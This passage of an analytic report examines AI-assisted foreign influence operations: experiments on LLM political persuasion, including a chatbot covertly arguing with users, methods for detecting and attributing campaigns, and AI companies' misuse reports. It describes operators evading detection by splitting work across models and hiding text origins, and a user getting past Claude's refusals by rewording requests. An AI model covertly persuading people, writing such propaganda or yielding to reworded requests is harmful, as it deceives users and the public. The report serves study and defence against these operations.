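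The team then tested 20 of the articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, on 880 American adults. Participants read an article, then rated their agreement with its main claim and the credibility of the website. Articles from both periods made people more likely to agree with the claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants found the site equally credible whichever period the article came from.

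The model therefore let the operators publish more articles without noticeably changing how persuasive they were. The study doesn't report how many people read the site. The yacht story did spread, but the operators invented it and it wasn't part of the rewritten news, so the extra articles may have added little to the site's reach.

Josh Goldstein, who led the 2023 forecast, had already found something similar. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey experiment that showed Americans articles by foreign propagandists and articles by GPT-3. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, and under some conditions they were as persuasive as the real propaganda once a person had improved the prompt or picked the best output.

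### Persuasion by conversation

Current models are much stronger than GPT-3, and researchers now test them mostly in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models for nine minutes on average. The model tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group.

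Propagandists mostly publish text that people read without replying, so the weaker effect of static messages is more relevant to them. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies that the message moved people by about seven points. A month later, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained.

Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. This is reason to doubt that GoLaxy's detailed profiles would make its messages much more convincing, though the profiles could still help operators choose whom to approach. Extra training helped more. Hackenburg and colleagues used it to raise the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, matching an older version of GPT-4o. An operator could run such a model privately but would first need a way to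 train it. The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations with records of how people's opinions had changed. Their methods also made the models less accurate, which would not deter a propagandist.

An operator's choice among the leading models may matter less. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four of them on 6,157 people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest estimated effect and Grok 4 the smallest, but their margins of error overlapped.

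These experiments measured opinions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) covers seven studies and notes that researchers have used measures ranging from policy support to compliance, some much closer to real behavior than others. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured behavior directly by asking 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses after a chatbot conversation of about seven minutes. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, people whose chatbot argued for the petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the other.

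The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures (the correlations were 0.05 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero). Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An operation that only motivates its existing supporters could therefore still affect behavior. But signing takes little effort, and the results may not apply to harder choices.

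Voters' views of a well-known candidate may be harder to change. The commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* describes experiments by Lin and colleagues in which a model tried to improve people's opinion of a national candidate. The model succeeded only with people who had opposed the candidate, and it was least effective in the highly polarized United States.

### Why a feed is different

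Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who had not. The researchers gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks, the chatbot began arguing against a randomly chosen group's views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The rest kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

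Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points after the open conversation and by 1 point after the hidden persuasion, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Much of the gap came from differences in exposure. The chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. People who did get the message also moved less, by an estimated 0.068. The hidden arguments ran to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open ones. Even so, participants rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

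A covert social media post is more like the 54-word aside than the nine-minute conversation. The reader did not ask for it, may not know the account and can scroll past. Other posts in the feed may contradict it. A chatbot company also has far more control over what its users see than a foreign operator has over a feed. But an operator can repeat a message from many accounts that seem unrelated, which Velez and colleagues did not test. They chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, so the effect might be smaller in a heated election.

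The closest evidence on short comments, which Chinese operators write in bulk, comes from *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (Donati and Song, 2026). Donati and Song showed posts by Color of Change, a racial justice organization, to about a million American Facebook users. The posts appeared with no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. Opposing comments raised reactions, comments and shares by about 43% compared with no comments. In a separate survey experiment, opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and cut donations to the organization by 7.2%.

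So comments from two hostile strangers can affect the people who read them. However, Facebook users had to expand the post to see which side the comments took, and only about 0.3% did. The comments were also written by real users on a subject they cared about. A foreign operator's comments might be less convincing, or readers might take them for genuine ones.

### The argument over harm

Felix Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, writes that the scenario in which persuasive AI skews elections "isn't even close". The operations' small audiences and the weak effect of hidden persuasion support this view. Alarm about the operations can help the people running them. Staff on a Chinese or Russian campaign can use foreign headlines about its power to impress their superiors, and warnings about fake accounts can make people distrust real ones. Claims of foreign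 interference can also add to doubts about election results, as in South Korea.

Warning people that a chatbot is politically biased can weaken its corrections of misconceptions, though a similar warning might also weaken propaganda. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested a chatbot that tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less successful with people who had been led to think it favored the opposing party.

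The opposing argument is that investigators mostly expose clumsy operators, so more careful ones would not appear in the table of ratings. CopyCop's leaked instructions and the report on the Takaichi campaign both came to light because the operators were careless. An operation may also matter before it has an audience. OpenAI thought the Burke Institute was significant mainly because its operators had built a credible-looking institution that they could expand later.

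This argument is stronger for small operations than for large ones, because a campaign that reaches millions leaves public traces, though investigators may mistake it for a domestic one or recognize it too late. Doublethink Lab published its findings on the 100 Taiwanese accounts six days after the vote.

Simon also warns that AI could gradually erode trust in institutions, and considers this a greater danger than AI swinging an election. The experiments lasted weeks and mostly covered single issues, so they can't test this. Trust can also fall because of scandals, economic trouble or domestic politics, so a survey that finds a decline can't show how much foreign propaganda contributed. Velez and colleagues point out that even the small effect they measured could matter in a close election.

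### What study would decide it

Only platforms have records of who saw which posts, so a decisive study would need a platform's help. Platforms sometimes watch a suspicious network before removing it. During that time, a platform could hide the network's posts from a random half of the users who would otherwise see them. Researchers would survey both halves on the issues in the posts and on their trust in elections and the news, and check whether they voted. The difference between the halves would show the operation's effect. No one seems to have published such an experiment on a foreign influence operation.

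The study would need about 14,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 standard deviations with a simple comparison, though surveying the same people beforehand would reduce this number. If only one in ten people surveyed would have seen the posts, the average effect would be a tenth as large and the study would need a hundred times as many people, about 1.4 million in each group. The platform's records of who would have seen the posts are therefore essential.

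Such a study would cover only networks that the platform had already caught. To find out whether these are just the clumsy ones, the platform would also have to investigate a random sample of accounts with large political audiences as thoroughly as it investigates suspects. The low reach of the known operations would be reassuring if this turned up few unknown foreign ones, but a poor guide to the rest if it turned up many.

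Measuring a slow loss of trust would mean hiding the posts of every known network from the same group of users for years and surveying them repeatedly. The ethical problem is that everyone else would keep seeing propaganda that the platform could have removed. Researchers could avoid this by using Donati and Song's method to test comments written in the style of a foreign operation, provided they told participants afterward. Donati and Song bought advertisements and used Facebook's ordinary tools to control which comments people saw, so they did not need the company's cooperation.

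## How are the operations detected and attributed?

Investigators usually detect an influence operation by finding a group of accounts that the same people seem to control, and rarely by noticing that a machine wrote a post. They then try to work out where those people are and whom they work for. AI providers, platforms and outside researchers see different parts of an operation, and often none of them can see who ordered it.

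### What each observer can see

A provider can read its users' requests, which operators tend to write with less care than their posts. The people behind the data center campaign posed as Americans, but OpenAI could see that they prompted ChatGPT in simplified Chinese and asked for the output in English. A provider can also see when its users are active and can often tell if they are using a VPN. Some users paste in internal documents. The person who wrote articles for the invented Dr Manuel Godsin gave ChatGPT edits and feedback in Russian, apparently from a manager. OpenAI says it looks for patterns in an actor's behavior and doesn't judge single exchanges. A request to translate a paragraph, for example, is harmless on its own. But the provider can't track the text after a user copies it out of the chatbot.

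A platform has records of the accounts that post the text, including when each account opened, which devices and internet addresses its owner uses, and who pays for advertisements. Meta used such records to report that a network posing as Taiwanese had paid in Hong Kong dollars and yuan. Outsiders can't check these records, so nobody could settle Meta's dispute with Taiwanese officials over the 2,700 Threads accounts.

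Facebook makes a little of its data on Pages public. Six Pages posing as Argentine news outlets, part of the campaign to defend the Russian "cult leader", all opened on October 14 or 15, 2025. Four of them showed their managers' locations, and OpenAI found only Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan listed. But a platform has no record of the prompts or of what the same people do on other platforms.

Outside researchers rely on public evidence, mainly published text, links, account details and website registrations. They can compare this material across many platforms and sites, as VIGINUM did with CopyCop, but it disappears quickly. The ChatGPT user who reported on the campaign against Takaichi wrote that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. When OpenAI's investigators searched the open web for that campaign, they probably found only what was left, as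 any outsider would have.

### Matching a prompt to a post

The best evidence that an operation used a particular model is a published text that matches one in the provider's records. Investigators search online for a distinctive sentence from those records and check that it was posted after the model generated it. They then look for other accounts linked to the one that posted it, and can search the provider's records for those accounts' posts.

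The dates matter because an ordinary reader might also produce a match by pasting a published article into ChatGPT to translate or summarize it. In the Argentine case, a Russian-speaking user edited an article in ChatGPT on October 26. It appeared online the next day under the name of an apparently Spanish-speaking journalist, and a fake account then cited it as a refutation of *Rolling Stone*'s reporting.

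A match is also stronger evidence when the text is long or when several texts match. Two strangers could easily write the same five-word complaint about electricity prices, but they would not independently write six of the seven tweets that a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar got from one prompt. A match shows where a text came from, but not who runs the account that posted it. The X and Telegram accounts that carried the Rybar texts sometimes posted material that OpenAI's models had not written, so their owners may have been customers or partners of the ChatGPT user.

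Operators sometimes edit the text, so a search for exact copies misses it, but a person comparing the two versions can still see the match. OpenAI found an Argentine article that was almost identical to ChatGPT's version except that someone had removed the em dashes. On a Ghanaian site, removing the em dashes left a garbled sentence.

Researchers without access to a provider's records rely on mistakes by the operator, such as when a Chinese content farm left a prompt in a post in Taiwan. If the operator makes no such mistake, they have to judge the text itself.

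### Why judging single posts fails

Suppose a platform carries 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 belong to an operation. A detector that catches 90% of the operation's posts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 900 posts from the operation and 9,990 innocent ones. Only about 8% of the flagged posts would belong to the operation.

Catching more of the operation's posts barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If the detector caught all 1,000 posts, that share would rise only to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would instead raise it to 47%, so a buyer of such a tool should ask about false alarms first.

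The arithmetic holds only if the detector recognizes an operation's posts, but most commercial detectors are designed to recognize AI-written text. They can therefore flag the many honest people who have a chatbot polish their posts and miss the many propagandists who still write their own.

Judging whole accounts works better than judging single posts. Suppose each account in the example wrote 20 posts, so the operation has 50 accounts and other people have 49,950. The platform flags an account only if the detector flags at least five of its 20 posts. It would catch practically all 50 operation accounts. If false alarms fell at random, it would wrongly flag fewer than one innocent account on average.

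False alarms aren't spread randomly across users, because a person who runs every post through a chatbot will set off an AI detector repeatedly. If all the false alarms came from the same 1% of innocent users, the platform would flag about 500 of them along with the 50 operation accounts, and only 9% of its flags would be right. Pooling an account's posts therefore helps only if the detector measures something that ordinary people don't do habitually. *X-Troll* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also classifies an account by its whole history of posts, and looks for propaganda techniques such as emotionally loaded language. That avoids confusing AI use with propaganda, but sincere partisans use loaded language too.

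### The forensic study of CopyCop

Icard and colleagues had an easier task, because VIGINUM and Recorded Future had already identified the CopyCop sites. To find out how the operators had produced the articles, they compared 2,646 French articles from 84 of the sites, published between December 2024 and December 2025, with 2,385 articles on similar subjects by journalists at 12 French outlets. The CopyCop articles aren't a random sample, because the sites were already going offline and the team collected what it could still reach.

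The researchers had a language model, Qwen3.6, read every CopyCop article and mark any trace of a prompt. It marked 238 articles, or 9%, on 50 of the 84 sites.

- In 115 articles, the text included a comment on the task, such as a note that the original article did not mention Macron.
- In 81, mostly on one site, it adopted a role, typically that of an expert with more than 30 years of experience.
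- In 42, it contained stray English, including the half-French phrase "But may be que".

These counts are approximate because nobody checked them against human judgments. One of the study's examples of stray English is an invitation to subscribe to new posts by email. Ordinary blogging software also adds that line, so it may not have come from a model.

The model's ten-point checklist is much stronger evidence. It appeared at the top of an article about Jeffrey Epstein and listed criticism of Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership as added. It marked the point about French economic problems as not applicable because the original article didn't mention them. The operators therefore seem to have used the same instructions whatever the subject. The complete list comes from one article, but shorter notes in others suggest that the operators used similar instructions for those too.

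Nearly 10% of the articles also shared more than half of their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the newspaper articles. The collection's articles quoted people about a third as often as the newspaper articles did, which fits the instruction to leave out other media. The two sets differed in both AI use and propaganda, so these comparisons can't separate the two effects. A third set of ordinary news articles rewritten by AI would have helped.

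To identify the model, the team relied on the idea that a language model changes a text less when a model wrote it. They had seven models rewrite each article in response to seven prompts and measured how much of the text changed. Recorded Future had suspected three versions of Llama 3, and all three changed the CopyCop articles less than the newspaper articles, as expected. But so did Mistral, which showed the largest difference, and Zephyr, which is based on Mistral. Qwen showed no clear difference, and Gemma changed the CopyCop articles more.

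The result is consistent with Llama 3 but doesn't rule out other models. The gap was also small: the source of the article explained only about 2% of the variation in the scores once other factors were set aside. The researchers compared group averages and gave no accuracy rate for single articles, so their results don't support using the method to decide whether a particular article came from CopyCop. The leaked instructions are far better evidence that a model wrote the articles, and Dougan's statements are better evidence of which model it was.

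### Looking at behavior

Operators can reword a post in seconds, but changing how their team works is harder. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) tested whether behavior alone could expose fake accounts on Reddit. Reddit had linked 944 accounts to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts, but most had no activity left to study. The researchers used 99 of them and about 12,000 ordinary users, with data from 2015 to 2018.

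The researchers recorded each user's sequence of actions, such as starting a thread or replying to someone, and the response each action got. One program learned the user's habits from this sequence, and another classified the user as fake or ordinary. This method had a macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to performance on fake and ordinary accounts, of 94.9%, compared with 91.2% for a program that read the text. The gap was much wider when the programs saw only a user's first three actions, at 91.4% against 74.2%. The Russian accounts often began by starting several threads in a row, while ordinary newcomers usually replied to other people.

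The Russian accounts were also about twice as likely to post again within a minute. They were most active between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, which the researchers took as a sign that the accounts were targeting Americans in the morning. Those hours are also mid-afternoon in St Petersburg, where the agency had its offices, so the timing may just reflect the operators' working hours.

Three of the 99 accounts consistently passed as ordinary because they mostly replied to people. Replying used to take time and good English, which may be why most of the Russian accounts avoided it. Language models can now write replies quickly and in good English, so this way of passing as ordinary matters more than it did in 2018. The researchers recommend analyzing accounts' behavior together with their text and sending doubtful cases to a human analyst.

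Accounts that are hard to detect individually can also be detected as a group. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) describes a network of automated accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts promoting cryptocurrency scams. Each account could look normal on its own, but they all posted and interacted in very similar ways.

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how well such group detection works when a language model writes the posts. They took real messages from up to 195 Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran and added fictional campaigns of five to 20 channels, so they knew which channels were fake. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four that pushed the campaign's message. They then scored five detectors, with 1 meaning that a detector ranked every fake channel above every real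 one and 0.5 meaning that it did no better than guessing.

| What the detector compares | Campaigns it found | Campaigns it missed or found less well |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts (1.00) | Posts that a model had reworded (0.36 to 0.53) |
| Timing | Posts within five minutes of each other (0.95 to 0.97) | Posts spread over six hours (0.42 to 0.54) |
| Shared links | Posts with the same link (1.00) | Posts without links (no useful signal) |
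| Similar wording | Reworded posts with distinctive invented names (0.86 to 0.93) | A campaign of only five channels (0.63) |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day per channel, even in two languages (1.00) | One vague post a day per channel (0.87 to 0.94) |

The last score looks good but is misleading for the same reason as the detector in the worked example. Real channels far outnumbered fake ones, and an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign.

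The errors also fell unevenly. For one of these quiet campaigns, a detector set to catch 80% of the fake channels wrongly flagged 17% of the real ones. It flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The detector that compared wording had a different bias. During the war between Iran and Israel, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. Channels that relay the same agencies or official statements resemble one another. A platform that used either detector to remove accounts automatically would punish some political communities much more than others.

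Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tried their detectors in a simulation of Telegram where a language model wrote all the posts. None of the detectors worked, because the innocent channels' posts were about 40 times more alike in meaning than those of real channels. Real users' posts are unlikely to become that similar, but detection will get harder as more people write with the same few models.

### How operators hide, and what remains

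Some operators split their work between models, so no single provider sees all of it. The user behind the African articles asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Gemini, Google's model, and used an image apparently made with Gemini as the banner of a Facebook Page about Kenya. Others run a model on their own computers, which leaves the provider with no evidence. Many also try to disguise the text. The African user asked for articles in the style of a human journalist, and the people promoting the Burke Institute wanted no trace of Russian. With a hosted model, such a request can give the operator away, since few honest users need to hide which country they are in.

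None of this hides the accounts, and operators who want many accounts tend to open them together. OpenAI found five Bluesky profiles impersonating the Chinese dissident Hui Bo, all created on December 5, 2024. Operators also still need domain names for their websites and a means of payment for their advertisements. A rare slogan like the one about Takaichi connects the accounts that post it, whether a person or a model wrote the posts.

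More automation might not remove these traces. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a small social network of 50 accounts, all run by language models. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. When told only who their teammates were, these ten followed one another, repeated similar messages and reshared the same posts almost as much as when they could vote on strategy. Investigators look for this kind of pattern. But the ten accounts had no instructions to avoid getting caught, and a real operator would probably add some.

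Olejnik suggests that consistency might be another clue. The invented political characters in his experiment kept steadily to their assigned views and tone, whereas real people vary more from one subject to the next. He did not test this on real accounts, and an operator could add some variation.

### Why "likely originated in China" doesn't mean "ordered by Beijing"

Attribution involves several separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

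| Claim | Evidence that could support it | How far OpenAI went in the data center case |
|---|---|---|
| The operators are in a particular country | Language of prompts, working hours, technical records | "Likely originated in China" |
| They work for a particular organization | Internal documents, links to known staff | Probably a private technology company, which OpenAI did not name |
| The organization works for a government | Contracts, payments, reports to officials | Probably has provincial-level government clients |
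| National leaders ordered the campaign | Orders, intercepted messages, testimony | No such claim |

Even the country an operation is run from can be uncertain. People in Singapore and Malaysia also write simplified Chinese, and a VPN hides a user's location. A US intelligence directive defines "likely" as a 55% to 80% chance and "very likely" as 80% to 95%. OpenAI uses both phrases without giving numbers, so readers can't tell how much more confident it was that the Burke Institute's promoters were in Russia ("very likely") than that the data center operators were in China. Its headline for the Burke case, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, leaves out "very likely".

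Attribution also becomes less certain with each claim that depends on the one before. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance the operators are in China, a 70% chance that, if so, they work for a government contractor, and a 50% chance that, if they do, the client asked for this campaign. The chance that all three are true is 28%. A contractor may also choose its own targets to impress officials and win more work, which could serve the Communist Party's interests even if no one ordered it.

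OpenAI was more cautious about attributing the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts. Their users wrote like people in China's police system, asking about petitioners and protests, and one called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for paid commenters. OpenAI concluded that the accounts were probably supporting the Party's interests but could not establish which institution they belonged to. One of the "Tech and Tariffs" X accounts had posted images of President Marcos that the "Nine-emdash Line" accounts had also shared. OpenAI rightly judged this insufficient to prove a connection, since anyone can copy an image.

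Other accounts of the data center case were less careful. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) attributes it to "operators working on behalf of Beijing", although the clients OpenAI described were provincial. *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* (Nickel, Khorram and Wendler, 2026) says China was "likely" behind the campaign, but its photo caption mentions "China-backed operatives". Gizmodo's *OpenAI adds fuel to Republican drive to label anti data center movement* refers to "government-backed Chinese hackers", though OpenAI's report on the campaign describes fake comments and images, not hacking.

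### What a false attribution costs

By the time OpenAI published its findings in June 2026, some American investors were already blaming China for opposition to data centers. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that Kevin O'Leary, a television personality backing a 40,000-acre project in Utah, accused China of stirring up the project's opponents, who insisted that their protests were their own. The article also describes Facebook pages that criticized data centers in particular states and were run from Bangladesh. That location is evidence of deception if a page is presented as local, but it isn't evidence of Chinese involvement, because people abroad also run such pages for advertising money.

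Others went further and accused local activists of taking Chinese money. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* describes wealthy investors who named opponents of their projects but could not link them to China. Several groups named in one report denied having Chinese funding, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). Darren Linvill, whose group at Clemson University tracks foreign influence campaigns, looked for a coordinated Chinese effort and told the reporter, "We haven't found much." Another researcher, quoted in *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, found that Americans were leading the online campaign.

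Opposition to data centers was large enough to explain without foreign influence. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported an August poll in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area, up 12 points since early spring. OpenAI found no evidence that the Chinese posts had spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own accounts.

A false accusation of this kind hurts the people it names, who can't easily prove they aren't taking foreign money. It lets officials and companies dismiss a complaint without answering it. Republican lawmakers were already calling for an investigation into foreign influence before OpenAI's report appeared. A false accusation also gives the foreign operators credit for a movement they didn't build, and makes the next accurate warning easier to dismiss, a problem South Korea already has.

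Saying too little is also a mistake, because voters may want to know that some of the people arguing with them are in another country. Identifying exactly which accounts were foreign, without judging the argument, avoids both errors. In the data center case, the fake American accounts often linked to genuine news stories about electricity prices, and those stories were no less accurate because a Chinese contractor had shared them.

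## What do AI companies report, and what do their reports leave out?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly publish reports on people who misuse their services, including covert propagandists. These reports have exposed operations that outsiders would probably have missed. But each company chooses which cases to describe, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't say how many they found in total, so their reports can't show how common this misuse is or whether it is growing. EU law doesn't require the companies to publish these cases.

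### Who publishes

OpenAI has published about ten of these reports since February 2024. Most covered propaganda alongside hacking and scams, and the June 2025 report covered ten cases. The latest are narrower. The June 2026 report covers two Chinese campaigns about American technology, and the August one covers only the International Burke Institute.

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* followed in October 2026 and covered one Russian and one Iranian case. The Russian operators ran a sham research platform, the Social Research Center, and hired people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five on the Breakout Scale,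 the first time it had given that rating, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI also examined what the operators in both cases had told their superiors about their success. False stories placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

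Anthropic has published four reports, in March, August and November 2025 and September 2026. The first described a commercial operation that sold influence to clients. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) says the operation had about 100 fake accounts. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the operation was new because Claude wrote the posts and also decided when each account should comment on, like or share a real user's post, based on the political persona the operators had given the account.

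Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

| Company | How often | Countries named | Evidence shown | Technical indicators | Reach rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every two to five months | Mostly China, Russia and Iran | Descriptions of prompts, screenshots of matching posts | Some websites, accounts and hashtags | Usually, on the Breakout Scale |
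| Anthropic | Four reports since March 2025 | In 2026, Russia, Iran, Turkey, France, the United Arab Emirates, Bangladesh and Kenya, among others | Descriptions of prompts, extracts from operators' files, some matching posts | Lists of websites, accounts and servers | On the same scale, for eight of the nine cases in 2026 |
| Google (bulletins on its own platforms) | Quarterly | China, Russia and others | Short summaries with numbers of blocked channels and sites | Few | No |

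Google's bulletins mostly concern YouTube channels and news sites, and its researchers report separately on misuse of its models. Microsoft tends to publish research on particular operations and hacking groups. It named Storm-1516, for example, and in July 2026 it described a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic later reported that suspected Russian spies had used Claude while using this method.

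xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Chinese providers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, don't seem to publish a comparable series of reports. A Chinese company would take a serious risk by exposing a campaign run for its own country's police. Meta reports on fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram, but it can't see what people do with downloaded copies of its Llama models.

AI companies' reports leave out a large part of the market. In May 2026, Chinese companies accounted for more than 35% of the total in a ranking of model makers by OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Happe and colleagues caution that the ranking omits people who use models directly through the companies that make them.

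### What the reports have achieved

The best argument for provider reports is that one customer's account can reveal a whole network. One of Anthropic's nine cases began with an account whose user had Claude write and rewrite articles for about 70 invented news sites. The prompts specified a fixed format and exact lengths so that software could publish the results automatically. The user had some stories rewritten with opposite slants for different audiences, and signed the articles with the names of fictitious journalists.

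Anthropic found that all the sites ran on the same hosting setup and traced them to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. Each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the posts. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, mainly for the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Few real people seem to have responded. Anthropic could not confirm who had paid for the work. It published the identifier that the sites shared so that others can look for more sites.

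With CopyCop, whose operators run their model privately, VIGINUM had to link the sites from the outside, without a customer record to start from.

Anthropic also found that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to produce propaganda against Moldova's government by turning local news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. These ran on the outlet's Telegram channel and the site of RIA Novosti, a state news agency, and other outlets repeated them so that each story seemed to have independent confirmation. The same person spread invented claims about President Sandu before the September 2025 election. Anthropic matched one Telegram post, which had about 2,000 views, to Claude's text, but could not tell how much of the outlets' output came from Claude.

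### What a ban can't do

The owner of a banned account can open another. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing fake news for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that had lost power. The Russian operation Stop News appeared in OpenAI's October 2024 report and again in OpenAI (2025), so the first exposure did not end it.

Operators can also switch providers. After OpenAI sent Anthropic a tip about repeat offenders on ChatGPT, Anthropic found an account in Kenya that produced political tweets in batches of 50. Such tips work only among companies that keep records and share them. A tip to the maker of an open-weight model can't stop an operator who already has the files. The people behind the campaign against Takaichi probably turned to such models after ChatGPT refused to help.

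Refusals have similar limits. A Turkish company used Claude to build a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with about 1,000 fake X accounts. Claude refused several requests and identified one document as material for political defamation. The user then negotiated milder wording and kept building the same product.

The effect of a ban depends on what the operators used the model for. The operators of the Social Research Center mostly lost a tool for editing their internal reports. The Burke Institute's promoters lost a tool for writing social media posts, but the ban did not affect the institute's website. Publicity probably did the institute more harm, since the people whose names it had used could now object.

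### What the reports leave out

Without knowing how many operations use a company's model, readers can't tell whether the company has a small problem or detects little of a large one. If 200 covert operations use one company's model and 20 use a rival's, and each company catches ten, both can report ten cases, although the first has missed 190 operations and the second only ten. A company that publishes more cases than last year may have more propagandists among its users, or just more investigators.

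The published cases aren't a representative sample. Anthropic says it chose "the most notable and novel threat activity" rather than typical misuse. None of its nine influence cases in 2026 originated in China, while many of OpenAI's did. Chinese propagandists may prefer ChatGPT, or Anthropic may have found other cases more interesting. Anthropic also classified a Chinese operation that planned to use bots against Uyghur journalists as surveillance rather than influence.

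The companies rate the reach of the operations they report, and they don't seem to apply the Breakout Scale the same way. Anthropic placed the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they had reached anyone beyond those channels. OpenAI put "Nine-emdash Line", which also posted on several platforms without breaking out, in Category Two. Any comparison or average of the companies' ratings would partly reflect this difference.

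Outsiders can check only part of each case. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that researchers listed by the Burke Institute denied being affiliated with it, which supports OpenAI's account of the website. But only OpenAI has the records behind its claim that the website's promoters were in Russia. The evidence is better when an independent group reaches the same conclusion. For example, All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks Russian mercenaries, alerted Anthropic to a propagandist in the Central African Republic and separately confirmed who was involved.

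The companies give uneven attention to the countries this report covers. Three of Anthropic's nine cases clearly involve Europe: the French agency, the articles about Moldova, and a user linked to the United Arab Emirates who compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament. None is mainly about Taiwan, Japan, South Korea or the Philippines. OpenAI wrote one sentence about the "Tech and Tariffs" users' requests for Japanese and Traditional Chinese text and gave no examples, so a Taiwanese or Japanese researcher would have nothing to search for. The companies may have found little in these languages, or may have fewer people who can judge whether a Korean comment is suspicious.

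The reports also come late. Anthropic's report covers accounts it stopped from December 2025 onward, at least two months after Moldova voted, and the public learned of the case about a year after the election. Some delay is reasonable, because a company has to investigate and may learn more by watching the accounts, but voters can't use a warning published after the election.

### The data center report

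In June 2026, OpenAI published a report that matched its commercial interests. Its first case, "Data Center Bandwagon", was the campaign that blamed data centers for rising electricity bills. The people running the campaign asked for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auctions, in which power plants bid to guarantee future supply, and based them on an article in a real regional newspaper. They posted the strips on X with hashtags such as #capacityauction.

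OpenAI needs data centers to run its models, and opponents were delaying data center projects across the United States. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing convenient, because presenting the opposition as partly foreign helps OpenAI's case for building. TechSpot objected to OpenAI's statement that the accounts "claimed" electricity prices were rising, since Bloomberg had found increases of up to 267% in areas near data centers. On the day OpenAI published its report, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate Chinese influence on the debate, according to *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*.

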